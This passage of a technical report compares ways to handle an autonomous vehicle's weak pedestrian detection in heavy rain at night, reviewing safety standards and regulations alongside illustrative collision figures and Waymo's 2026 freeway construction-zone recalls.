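- System modification improves the sensors, algorithms or actuators so that the system can keep working in the condition. Retraining belongs here.
- Functional restriction limits what the system may do, or where and when it may do it. This includes ODD restriction and speed caps.
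- Handing over authority passes control to a driver when the system can no longer cope.
- Measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse include clearer controls and warnings, and checks that the driver is attentive.

The fullest public account of how to use such measures is *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), written for the US Department of Transportation. It applies the 2019 edition, ISO/PAS 21448, to a hypothetical level 3 highway system, although that edition covered only automation levels 1 and 2. It identifies 81 potential triggering events and gives 126 example measures. The design improvements it lists include better algorithms, more diverse sensors, detecting sensor disturbances and recognising the approaching limits of the ODD. A redundant channel and a runtime monitor therefore fall into the same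 group as retraining.

Only three of the 126 measures restrict the function. They keep the car off reversible lanes without an adequate barrier, off roads where people may walk or cycle, and off roads with no lane markings, landmarks or lead vehicle to follow. The low count is weak evidence against restriction, because one restriction can achieve as much as many other measures. Avoiding unprotected reversible lanes, for example, could remove most of the risk of head-on crashes.

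Becker and colleagues also point out that drivers may not know about a restriction or understand it. A driver can hardly judge whether a barrier is adequate, so the car has to determine whether the lane is within its ODD. The 2022 edition deals with this by classing activation of the system outside the ODD given in the manual as "direct misuse", which developers must treat as a potential triggering condition (ISO, 2022). A carmaker that excluded heavy rain at night only in the manual would therefore still have to analyse what happens when owners switch the system on in those conditions.

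ISO counts the system's own state as part of the ODD, including its speed and what its sensors can perceive. The team could therefore write "drops cover less than 5% of the car's path in the image" into the ODD, and the same check would serve as both a restriction and a monitor.

The standard also distinguishes single-point insufficiencies, which can lead to hazardous behaviour by themselves, from multiple-point ones, which can do so only in combination with an insufficiency in another element. If the team adds a second sensor and accepts detections from either channel, the camera's weakness becomes a multiple-point one. The two channels can still fail together, because under the standard's definition a single triggering condition can activate both insufficiencies, as heavy rain might.

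### What a team has to repeat after a change

The team has to revisit the specification and the hazard analysis after any of these measures, even a restriction that leaves the software unchanged. If the team excludes rainy nights, it no longer has to show that the detector works well on them, but it has to analyse what a car does when a storm begins mid-trip. Becker and colleagues list a sudden change in the weather or the road as a separate triggering event, because the car may reach the limit of its ODD sooner than expected.

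Becker and colleagues advise that developers may have to reapply the process once they choose a specific camera or radar, since the earlier analysis could not have included that product's weaknesses. Runtime safeguards also create hazards, such as needless braking from a monitor or a stationary car from a fallback. The team can move the rainy-night scenario from Area 2 (known and hazardous) to Area 1 only when tests show that the measures work.

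The 2022 edition extended the standard to all levels of automation and added a clause on the period after release. A team that follows it has to keep monitoring the measure in service, for example by counting how often cars end up in heavy rain at night despite the exclusion. Remote assistance is also within the standard's scope if it can lead to a hazard, so an operator has to address the risk of wrong answers from remote workers.

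### Standards for AI components and automated vehicles

ISO 21448 covers neural networks in little detail. A 2021 draft gave machine learning about six pages of an informative annex, which contained guidance but no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills much of this gap. It covers how developers specify, collect and check training data, how they test a trained model, and which architectural measures, such as redundancy and monitoring, can limit the effect of its errors. It also covers monitoring and updating the model in service. The people who build the surrounding system still decide whether to exclude a condition from the ODD.

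ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of whole vehicles at levels 3 and 4. It replaced a 2020 technical report, ISO/TR 4804, in which the capabilities an automated vehicle needs already included switching to a degraded mode when performance is insufficient. A monitor that slows the car in the rain fits that description.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, contains a long list of topics that the safety case has to address, graded from mandatory to recommended. It doesn't prescribe a particular design or set a pass mark for performance. The company has to describe its ODD and show how the vehicle handles leaving it. A company that relies on machine learning has to defend its training data and test results, and one that relies on redundancy has to show that the redundant parts are independent enough.

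This makes UL 4600 useful for finding gaps in an argument, but a team can satisfy it with one or more of the five options. If the team chose a second sensor, it would soon find that it has almost no evidence that the two sensors are independent on rainy nights.

### UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426

Approval authorities apply UN Regulation 157 to level 3 lane-keeping systems. It does not cover how to train a network, but it requires the system to have strategies to detect and compensate for conditions, such as bad weather, that shorten its detection range. Examples include preventing activation, returning control to the driver and reducing speed. The manufacturer must describe its strategies, and a technical service assesses them.

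Suppose heavy rain cuts the distance at which the example car reliably detects people to 30 metres. With the earlier wet-road braking figures, the car can stop within that distance from 15 metres per second (54 km/h), so slowing to that speed would satisfy the intent of the rule. But the car must first detect that its range has fallen, and a detector that misses people does not automatically measure its own detection range.

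Regulation 157 is less strict about redundancy. A single perception error that occurs without a hardware failure "should not" cause a hazardous event, and the manufacturer has to explain how the design achieves this, for example with a second sensor. Fallback is compulsory, so if the driver ignores a takeover request, the car has to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre by itself.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles such as robotaxis. The manufacturer has to set measurable limits for the ODD, and the vehicle has to recognise them, anticipate leaving the ODD and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary. The conditions it has to recognise include precipitation, fog, light and time of day. A rule against driving in heavy rain at night would therefore be easy to express under this regulation, but the vehicle would have to enforce it itself rather than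 rely on a dispatcher to monitor the weather.

The manoeuvre should end in the safest possible place given the traffic and road, and braking should normally be no harder than 4 m/s². The vehicle may move again only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. A car that stopped in front of a fire station because it lost its remote connection would be hard to defend under this text, even if the stop protected its passengers.

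The regulation also gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which manufacturers may replace with another if they can justify it. To apply it to the example fleet, assume, as in the earlier variation, that half of the collisions in the slice are fatal and 1 in 20 are fatal elsewhere. Counting only pedestrian deaths, the options compare as follows.

| Measure | Deaths per hour of operation | Within 10⁻⁷? |
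|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Successful retraining | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | No, narrowly |
| Weather rule that removes 90% of the slice | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |

The weather rule passes even though each of the 2,000 remaining hours in heavy rain at night is as dangerous as before. An authority that looked only at this total would favour exclusion over a better detector. The figures for the two measures are invented and very close to the threshold, so neither result is conclusive.

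### The new UN regulation on automated driving systems

The UN's vehicle standards forum voted on wider rules on 24 June 2026. UN News called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of two parallel texts whose legal statuses are easy to confuse.

The first, UN Regulation 185, will bind the countries that apply it and let them recognise one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties on 30 July, and it becomes law unless more than one fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. The second, Global Technical Regulation 26, has the same technical content but works as a template for national rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of official session reports, lists the United States and China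 among those that voted for it.

Approval of the template does not make it American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should start a process to adopt all or part of it, or give written notice of why it cannot. A robotaxi company in San Francisco has no duty to follow the template until NHTSA finishes that process.

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises the main duties. The manufacturer must show, through a safety case and an audited management system, that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and must support this with simulation, track tests and road tests across the ODD. Retraining at the company's premises is acceptable, but the rules assume that the software does not learn while driving in ways that change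 its behaviour, so a team could not let each car adjust its own detector after a wet night.

Fallback rules differ between systems that need a user ready to take over and those that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a supplier of automotive security software, explains that a system that needs such a user must check that the user is ready before giving up control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's counterpart to the minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's national standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, similarly requires a level 3 system to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes while doing so.

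Sandhu and colleagues say that operation outside the ODD is a reportable event. Under the example team's weather rule, cars still drive in heavy rain at night for 2,000 hours a year. If each episode lasted half an hour, the fleet would leave its ODD 4,000 times a year, or about 11 times a day. A team that kept rainy nights in the ODD would drive ten times as many hours in the same dangerous conditions but have no such events to report. The reporting rule could therefore encourage companies to define the ODD too broadly, although the safety case would then have to show that the detector copes with rain.

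It is still uncertain how many of those episodes would need a report. British officials submitted a paper for a UN working session in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper sets out three possible ways to handle recording after a driverless system leaves its ODD. It also lists open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards. Another British paper raises the possibility of new requirements for what a vehicle does when it expects remote support and receives none, as can happen when many cars request help at once.

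Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the handover for a second phase of work. The existing text does not yet contain them. If too little time remained for a transition, the vehicle would have to skip the takeover procedure and go straight to a mitigated risk condition. This rule would matter in the earlier fog example, where a car that could not slow down would reach the fog about 7.5 seconds after the decision, too soon to give its driver the full 10 seconds.

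Regulators are also still working out how to treat retrained models. UN Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approval. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", which would regulate data, testing and changes through the company's processes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid re-approving every model update. That would suit a team that retrains every three months, but the authority would then depend on the company's own slice-by-slice tests to catch a new weakness.

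GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance on the evidence that manufacturers should provide. Officials expected to restructure the draft before a meeting in September. Without agreed guidance, two authorities could interpret the same evidence about performance on rainy nights differently.

### Monitoring in aviation

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats monitoring as part of the design of a machine-learning component. The paper distinguishes the domain in which the whole system operates from the smaller ODD of the learned component. The applicant should design the system to monitor whether the component's inputs stay within that ODD, in both parameter ranges and distribution. The paper is guidance for systems that assist or work with people, so a human crew is usually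 available if the component stops operating.

For the example fleet, this would mean giving the pedestrian detector its own ODD. The car could still operate on rainy nights, but the detector's ODD would end at a certain amount of water on the lens. Beyond that limit, the car would rely on radar or drive more slowly. Road regulations usually set the ODD for the whole driving function, so teams have less reason to document where each model stops being reliable.

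If the detector's ODD and training data both included rainy nights, however, these checks would not reveal the weak slice.

### The options side by side

In this table, "required" means every system within the document's scope must have the feature. "Recommended" means the document lists the feature as a suitable measure but does not make it mandatory, and "silent" means the document has no specific provision on it.

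| Document | Improving the model | ODD limits | Redundant channel | Runtime monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Recommended | Silent | Recommended | Recommended | Silent |
| UL 4600 | Evidence required if used | Required | Evidence required if used | Required for ODD exit | Required |
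| UN Regulation 157 | Silent | Required | Recommended | Required for reduced detection range | Required |
| UN Regulation 185 | Silent | Required | Silent | Required for ODD exit | Required |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Silent | Required | Silent | Required for the ODD | Required |

The regulations set strict requirements for limits and fallback but let the manufacturer choose the perception technology. This is sensible for rules meant to last many years, because a required sensor or training method could soon be out of date. In the ODD column, "required" means only that the manufacturer must state limits and respect them. None of these documents requires a company to exclude heavy rain at night.

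Most of the requirements in the monitor column concern ODD monitors, which give no alarm for a weak slice that lies inside the ODD. Regulation 157 comes closest to covering the example, because heavy rain shortens the detection range. None of the three regulations specifically requires an error predictor, though a manufacturer might need one to make its safety case convincing.

### Does any document rank the options?

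None of the six documents in the table ranks the five options. The headings in ISO 21448:2022 begin with system modification, but Becker and colleagues' list for the 2019 edition begins with functional restriction, so the order of the headings is poor evidence of a preference. Regulation 157 places the takeover request before the minimum risk manoeuvre in time, which does not mean that a takeover is the better measure.

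ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, ranks the ways a designer can reduce risk. The designer first removes hazards or reduces risk through inherently safe design, then adds guards and other protective devices, and finally tells users about the remaining risk. For a press that could crush a hand, the designer would first try to make the gap too narrow for fingers, then fit a guard that stops the press when opened, and only then attach a warning label, which cannot replace a guard that the designer could reasonably have fitted.

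There is a good case for borrowing this order, because removing a danger works every time, without relying on someone to notice and obey a warning. The order would also stop a carmaker from dealing with a weak slice by adding a sentence to the manual just because that is the cheapest option. The crashes that led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's camera warnings illustrate the weakness of warnings, since an alert just before impact gives the driver almost no protection.

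The first difficulty is deciding where each option belongs. Retraining changes the design, but it lowers a miss rate by an uncertain amount and can raise it elsewhere, so it is hardly "inherently safe" in the way a narrow gap is. Excluding rainy nights removes the hazard only if a weather feed or sensor detects the rain in time, so in practice it depends on a protective device.

Under ISO 12100, the designer determines the limits of the machine, including whether people may use it outdoors or in wet weather, before applying the three steps. The ODD is the closest equivalent to these limits for a car. By that logic, restricting the ODD redefines the machine, so it doesn't belong in the ranking.

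A second difficulty is that stopping a car may not be safe. Stopping a press nearly always is, and a guard on a press does not usually move the danger to someone outside the factory. But a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane can delay an ambulance, and keeping robotaxis off the road on rainy nights sends some passengers into human-driven cars.

The example fleet's figures are also evidence against a fixed order. A standard that always ranked design changes above protective devices would favour retraining, which left 0.69 collisions a year, over an always-active monitor, which left 0.40 under favourable assumptions. With more dangerous stops, the monitor's total rose to 1.30, and retraining would be the better of the two.

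Only the last of the three steps in ISO 12100, information for use, transfers well to cars. A team should not rely on a warning or a line in the manual where it could practicably make the car slow down, stay away or detect the person. To choose among those three measures, it has to compare the evidence for each on its own slice.

### How US recalls treat a restriction

The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, May 2026). NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) discussed safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448, and UL 4600 as "process measures" that might form part of a future framework. In July 2026 the agency began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones.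 It is taking comments until July 2027. For now, NHTSA's treatment of the options is clearest in recalls.

Federal law requires a manufacturer to remedy a safety defect without charge by repair, replacement or refund. It does not list keeping the vehicle out of certain conditions as a separate remedy. Recall 26E026 raised the question of whether such a restriction can count as a repair, after Waymo had restricted its cars in response to flooding in San Antonio.

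In its letter of 11 May 2026, NHTSA recorded the weather constraints and map changes as an interim remedy and described the final remedy as still under development. Under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied", it required Waymo to describe the recall remedy in an amended report but set no deadline.

Waymo could therefore apply the restriction without waiting for approval, but doing so did not complete the recall. The company also has to file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. NHTSA can compare the reports with what happens on the road, as it did when it opened a query into the school-bus remedy.

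The letter does not show that NHTSA would reject a permanent restriction. Waymo had described the measure as interim and promised another remedy, so the agency did not have to decide. An earlier recall suggests that removing a capability can be a sufficient remedy. In 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose driver-assistance software could let them roll through stop signs at low speed, and it disabled the feature with an update.

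The Tesla and Waymo cases are only partly comparable. Tesla could disable rolling stops completely because its software decided when to perform them. Waymo has no such control over flooding, so its weather restriction works only as well as the forecasts and sensors behind it. If Waymo had offered that restriction as the final remedy, the Atlanta flooding a month later would have given NHTSA good reason to ask whether it was adequate.

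State regulators can impose their own restrictions through operating permits, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. A company may then have to satisfy one authority that it has remedied the defect and another about where its cars may drive in the meantime.

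## Choosing, combining and sequencing the measures

Standards and regulators leave the choice of measure mostly to the company, so the team needs its own way to choose. In the order below, the team first rules out measures that cannot work and then compares the cost of the rest.

### Seven questions

1. Where in the chain is the shortcoming? If the camera never captures the pedestrian, retraining cannot help. If the detector reports the pedestrian and the planner gives something else priority, a second sensor won't help much either.
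2. Is the present risk tolerable while the team builds a fix? If it isn't, the team restricts the system now and uses the remaining questions to decide what should replace the restriction.
3. Can a person or a system recognise the condition before the vehicle enters it? If not, the team cannot keep the vehicle out, and the vehicle has to cope with the condition or leave it.
4. Does any sensor carry the missing information? If a sensor already on the vehicle does, the team can retrain. If only another type does, the team has to install it. If none does, the choice narrows to driving more slowly or staying away.
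5. Is there a safe response in the time available? A runtime monitor is useful only if there is.
6. How much service would each remaining measure cost, and how would the passengers travel instead?
7. What evidence would allow the team to lift a restriction? The team should write this down before the restriction starts, while nobody is yet under pressure to end it.

This order differs from the one in ISO 12100, the machine-safety standard, which puts design changes first. A design change to a perception system can take months, and the cars keep driving in the meantime, so addressing the present risk has to come near the top.

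For a fleet already carrying passengers, the second question should come before the first, because a restriction can work before anyone knows whether the fault is in the lens, the network or the planner, as long as the team knows where or when the failures occur.

The harm from waiting depends on how long the fix will take. In the rain example, the weather rule prevents 0.9 collisions a year. Leaving the fleet unrestricted would add about 0.14 expected collisions over the eight weeks the team needs to retrain the detector, and 1.35 over the year and a half needed to prove the new miss rate on the road. A team might accept the first figure if it trusted its schedule, but software projects often run late.

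### The options compared on rainy nights

The table uses the example fleet's figures, with 1.0 collisions a year in heavy rain at night and 0.49 elsewhere. The monitor and the fallback it triggers share a row because neither works without the other. The monitor runs only in heavy rain at night and catches 80% of misses, and the fallback prevents the collision in 75% of those cases. The times are rough estimates.

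| Measure | Collisions left per year | Service lost | Time to deploy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | None | None | A limit on the fleet average is enough |
| Weather rule | 0.59 | At least 1.8% | About a day | Someone recognises the storm before it catches the cars |
| Retraining | 0.69 | None | 6 to 8 weeks, if the team has the data | The image shows the pedestrian, and nothing gets worse elsewhere |
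| Second sensor | 0.54 to 0.97 | None | 10 weeks of refitting, after months of preparation | The new sensor detects most of the people the camera misses |
| Monitor and fallback | 0.89 | About 0.001% | Several weeks | The alarm comes early enough, and stopping is safe |
| Weather rule, monitor and fallback | 0.53 | At least 1.8% | A day for the rule, weeks for the rest | The monitor works in the sudden storms that the rule misses |

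On these figures, the team should start with the weather rule, because it is the only measure that takes effect within days and it reduces service only slightly. The team should retrain the detector at the same time if the image review shows that the camera captures most of the missed pedestrians. Otherwise, it should add the second sensor instead of retraining. The monitor is worth adding in either case, since it protects people during hours that the weather rule doesn't cover.

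If both are feasible, the choice between retraining and a second sensor depends mostly on how often the sensor misses the same people as the camera. The team would learn more from a few weeks of staged crossings with a borrowed lidar on the roof than from refining the other figures.

No single measure meets the team's illustrative limit of 2 collisions per million hours if the limit applies to heavy rain at night on its own. Retraining leaves 10 per million hours, the monitor and fallback leave 20, and the sensor leaves between 2.5 and 24. The weather rule leaves the rate unchanged at 50 because it only reduces the hours spent in that condition. A team with such a limit has to combine measures that lower the risk within the condition.

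### How far the benefits multiply

Measures that act on different factors of the risk multiply in the simplest case:

collisions left in the slice = 1.0 × share of hours left × share of misses left × share of misses that still lead to a collision

The weather rule leaves 0.1 of the hours, retraining leaves 0.2 of the misses, and the monitor and fallback leave 0.4 of the collisions those misses would cause. The last share in the formula is relative to the present system, which has no monitor. Together, the measures would leave 0.008 collisions a year.

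The estimate of 0.08 collisions a year with both measures is probably too optimistic, because the measures can overlap. Retraining removes 8 of the current 10 misses a year, and the monitor catches 8 of the same 10. If retraining mainly fixes the easier cases, the 2 that remain may be the 2 that the monitor never catches. The monitor would then add nothing, and the two measures together would leave 0.2 collisions a year. The team should therefore measure the monitor's catch rate again on the retrained detector's misses.

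Adding measures also brings little further benefit after a while. The weather rule, monitor and fallback leave 0.04 collisions a year in the slice, while the rest of the fleet's driving still causes 0.49. Another sensor fitted only for rainy nights could prevent at most 0.04 collisions a year, so the team would do better to look for its next weak slice.

### A larger slice, and one that nobody can see coming

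The preferred measure depends heavily on how common the condition is and how early anyone can recognise it. The next table changes one of these two factors at a time and keeps the miss rates the same. In the last column, nobody can forecast the rain, so each car detects it only after it has started. The sensor row assumes a correlation of 0.2.

| Collisions left per year | Slice is 2% of hours | Slice is 20% of hours | 2% of hours, no forecast |
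|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1.49 | 10.4 | 1.49 |
| Excluding the condition | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| Retraining | 0.69 | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| Second sensor | 0.97 | 5.2 | 0.97 |
| Monitor and fallback | 0.89 | 4.4 | 0.89 |

If rainy nights make up 20% of the fleet's hours, as they might in a very wet city in winter, excluding them still leaves fewer collisions than any other single measure, but it removes at least 18% of the service. The company could accept that loss for a few weeks, and should with 10.4 collisions a year at stake, but it could hardly sustain a business that way.

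Lasting repairs become more attractive for the same reason. Fitting the second sensor would cost about $29,000 per collision prevented, a tenth of the earlier figure. Retraining is also much easier to validate, because an unrestricted fleet would meet 10,000 conflicts a year in the slice and could collect the required 1,500 in about eight weeks instead of a year and a half.

Retraining alone leaves 2.4 collisions per million hours, which is over the fleet-wide limit of 2. Adding the monitor and fallback brings the total down to 1.2 if their benefits multiply with those of retraining, but leaves it at 2.4 if they overlap completely. The team would have to determine how much the benefits overlap before lifting the exclusion.

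When nobody can forecast the rain, exclusion becomes a fallback, because each car has to find somewhere to stop after the rain begins. If each spell lasts half an hour and a car needs five minutes to get off the road, the fleet still spends about 3,300 hours a year in heavy rain at night, which causes 0.17 collisions. The fleet also makes 40,000 extra stops. If 1 stop in 100,000 causes a collision, as in the earlier calculation for needless stops, these add 0.4 collisions a year and bring the total to 1.06.

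At 1 collision per 10,000 stops, the stops alone would cause 4 collisions a year, and the fleet would be safer if it kept driving. Retraining is the best choice in this column because it doesn't depend on recognising the rain. The monitor is a good second choice because it stops a car only when the camera seems to be failing.

Some conditions cannot be detected even after the vehicle has entered them, such as a person under a dark umbrella whom the detector misses. These conditions cannot be excluded, and the monitor has to run all the time. With the same fallback, it would leave 0.70 collisions a year at the lower stopping risk and 1.60 at the higher one, which is worse than having no monitor.

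### Interim and lasting measures

An interim measure has to be quick to introduce and easy to reverse. A large reduction in service may be acceptable because it won't last long. ODD restrictions, speed caps and returning safety drivers to the cars usually qualify. A lasting measure can take months to introduce, but the company has to be able to sustain it for years. A second sensor is almost always a lasting measure, because refitting a fleet for only a few weeks is rarely worthwhile.

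The same restriction can be interim or permanent. If the slice makes up 2% of the hours, the company could decide to keep the weather rule for good. It should make that decision openly and meet the standard for a permanent exclusion, including evidence on what happens to cars caught in a storm. Otherwise, an interim rule can become permanent because nobody revisits it. Waymo's flood recall still appeared to have no final remedy more than seven months after its interim restriction. Setting a review date and naming a person who must renew or end the restriction would guard against this.

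### Waymo's freeway closures

The usual sequence is to restrict the system, fix it and then lift the restriction. Waymo followed this sequence on American freeways in 2026, but its cars entered closed lanes again after the fix.

The first events occurred in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. According to Waymo's July recall report to NHTSA, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures. The report does not give the restriction's area or end date.

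On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until the company had identified and dealt with the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Recall 26E035 covered all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) recorded the freeway restriction as an interim measure, with a software update to follow.

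In its first filing, which NHTSA dates 17 June, Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The distinction matters for the first of the seven questions. Better recognition would have helped in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise the signs, but it would do little for a car that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid another hazard. The filing does not divide the seven Bay Area entries between the two causes, so outsiders cannot tell which repair mattered more there.

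The remedy addressed both causes and combined most of the options. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one, which is a monitor with a fallback. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures better, which is close to an ODD restriction, and allowed remote assistants to do more if a car entered a zone anyway. The listed changes do not include a new sensor.

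Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, four weeks after the Bay Area entries, and had updated every driverless-capable car by 29 June. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Phoenix was first, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. According to the new recall report, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the company updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered coned-off freeway lanes. The quoted phrase suggests, though only weakly, that the update was meant to keep cars away from closures rather than help them recognise closures better.

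The three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November, but the recall report's date of 9 November is more likely to be right, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* placed the incident in the week before 17 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

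California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people were present. KQED reported that, in the DMV's view, this had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May entries. The order covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

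Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The pause affects Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Passengers can still travel on surface streets, but these trips take longer and pass more pedestrians and junctions.

On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It had no final remedy, and Rivers describes keeping the cars off freeways as the interim measure, which put Waymo back at the first step of the sequence. Waymo filed another recall the same day, over manual traffic control, but it had already finished the software update for that one on 6 November, according to Claims Journal.

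### Did the June remedy reduce the rate?

Cars still entered closed lanes after the remedy, so it did not eliminate the problem. The published counts cannot show whether it made these entries less frequent.

The recall reports list 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 events in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars had driven equally far on freeways in both periods, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 15%. But the fleet had grown by the autumn, and its return to freeways was gradual, so the autumn distance could have been much longer or shorter. The rate fell only if that distance was more than about 85% of the spring total. Judging the remedy requires Waymo's total freeway mileage for both periods, which the June and July filings do not include.

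The number of closed lanes the cars encountered would be an even better basis. Suppose they encountered 5,000 in the spring and 20,000 in the autumn. The rate would have fallen from 2.6 to 0.55 entries per thousand closures, a substantial improvement. If they had instead encountered 3,000 in the autumn, the rate would have risen to 3.7. These figures are invented, but a large change in encounters is plausible because roadworks vary by season and city.

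Even if exposure were equal and the events independent, chance would make counts of 13 and 11 compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds in the underlying rate to a doubling. But the events were not independent, as all 13 in the spring fell on three days. Several cars probably came upon the same closure, or the same kind of closure, on one night. The two recalls may also cover slightly different events, since one concerns construction zones and the other closed lanes.

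The choice of period also changes the result. Neither Rivers nor Wilkins mentions any entries in the 98 days from 25 June to 30 September, though eight incidents followed in the next 37 days. There may have been entries they don't mention, but if there were none and the cars drove as much on freeways as in the spring, an analyst who treated every event as independent could have concluded on 30 September, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at least elevenfold. Counting days with entries instead would have supported only a fall to about 40% of the earlier rate.

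A quiet summer would therefore have been weak evidence that the fix worked, though it could easily have looked strong. The restriction worked, since a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. The decision to lift it was the weak point. Waymo's July report lists the software changes but gives no test results or pass mark for returning to freeways, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company tested too little or whether the autumn closures differed from those it had tested.

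### When to lift a restriction

The DMV will keep its order in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no timetable. The condition is sensible, but the department should define "reliably" with a number. Without one, Waymo cannot plan its tests, and the department may find it hard to justify either keeping or lifting the order.

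A useful criterion would state a permitted rate of entries per closure encountered. It would also require tests for each cause the company has named, because a car could pass every test of recognition and still fail a test of priorities. To test recognition, engineers can stage closures with missing signs, widely spaced cones or poor light. To test priorities, they have to add a reason to leave the open lane, such as a stopped vehicle ahead, and check that the car still stays out of the closed lane.

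Much of this evidence can come from driving that puts few people at risk. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can still encounter real closures. The specialists should wait as long as is safe before intervening, because an early intervention hides whether the car would have entered the closed lane. When they do intervene early, the company can replay the recording in simulation to find out.

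Regulators can also lift a restriction in part. According to a California State Assembly paper, the DMV reinstated the permit of another company, Pony.ai, in 2022 but required a safety driver. The paper also notes that in 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In Waymo's case, the DMV could add a freeway restriction and leave the service running on surface streets. This does less damage and makes it easier to act early.

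The rain example can follow the same pattern. The weather rule leaves the fleet only about 100 conflicts a year in the slice, so the team cannot wait for road evidence before it reopens. It could proceed in three stages:

1. With the restriction still in force, the team replays stored recordings and stages crossings in the rain. It moves on after the equivalent of 300 independent crossings without a miss, provided that no other slice has got worse.
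2. It reopens rainy nights with safety drivers for the next 250 conflicts, about three months of normal service. A second miss brings the restriction back.
3. It reopens fully and keeps counting conflicts and misses. The monitor stays on.

If retraining had not helped, the detector would have about a 5% chance of passing the first stage, a 29% chance of passing the second, and about a 1.4% chance of passing both. A detector that had reached the target miss rate of 0.2% would pass the second stage 91% of the time but the first only about 55% of the time. The team should therefore plan for a longer test that allows a miss, and should not treat one failure as proof that retraining was useless.

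If a team's acceptance criterion requires it to demonstrate the 0.2% figure itself, the team must collect more crossings before it reopens without safety drivers. The team also has to find the misses in order to apply the rule for bringing the restriction back. Safety drivers can note every pedestrian the car fails to respond to, but in the third stage the team has to rely on lidar data or on people reviewing recordings.
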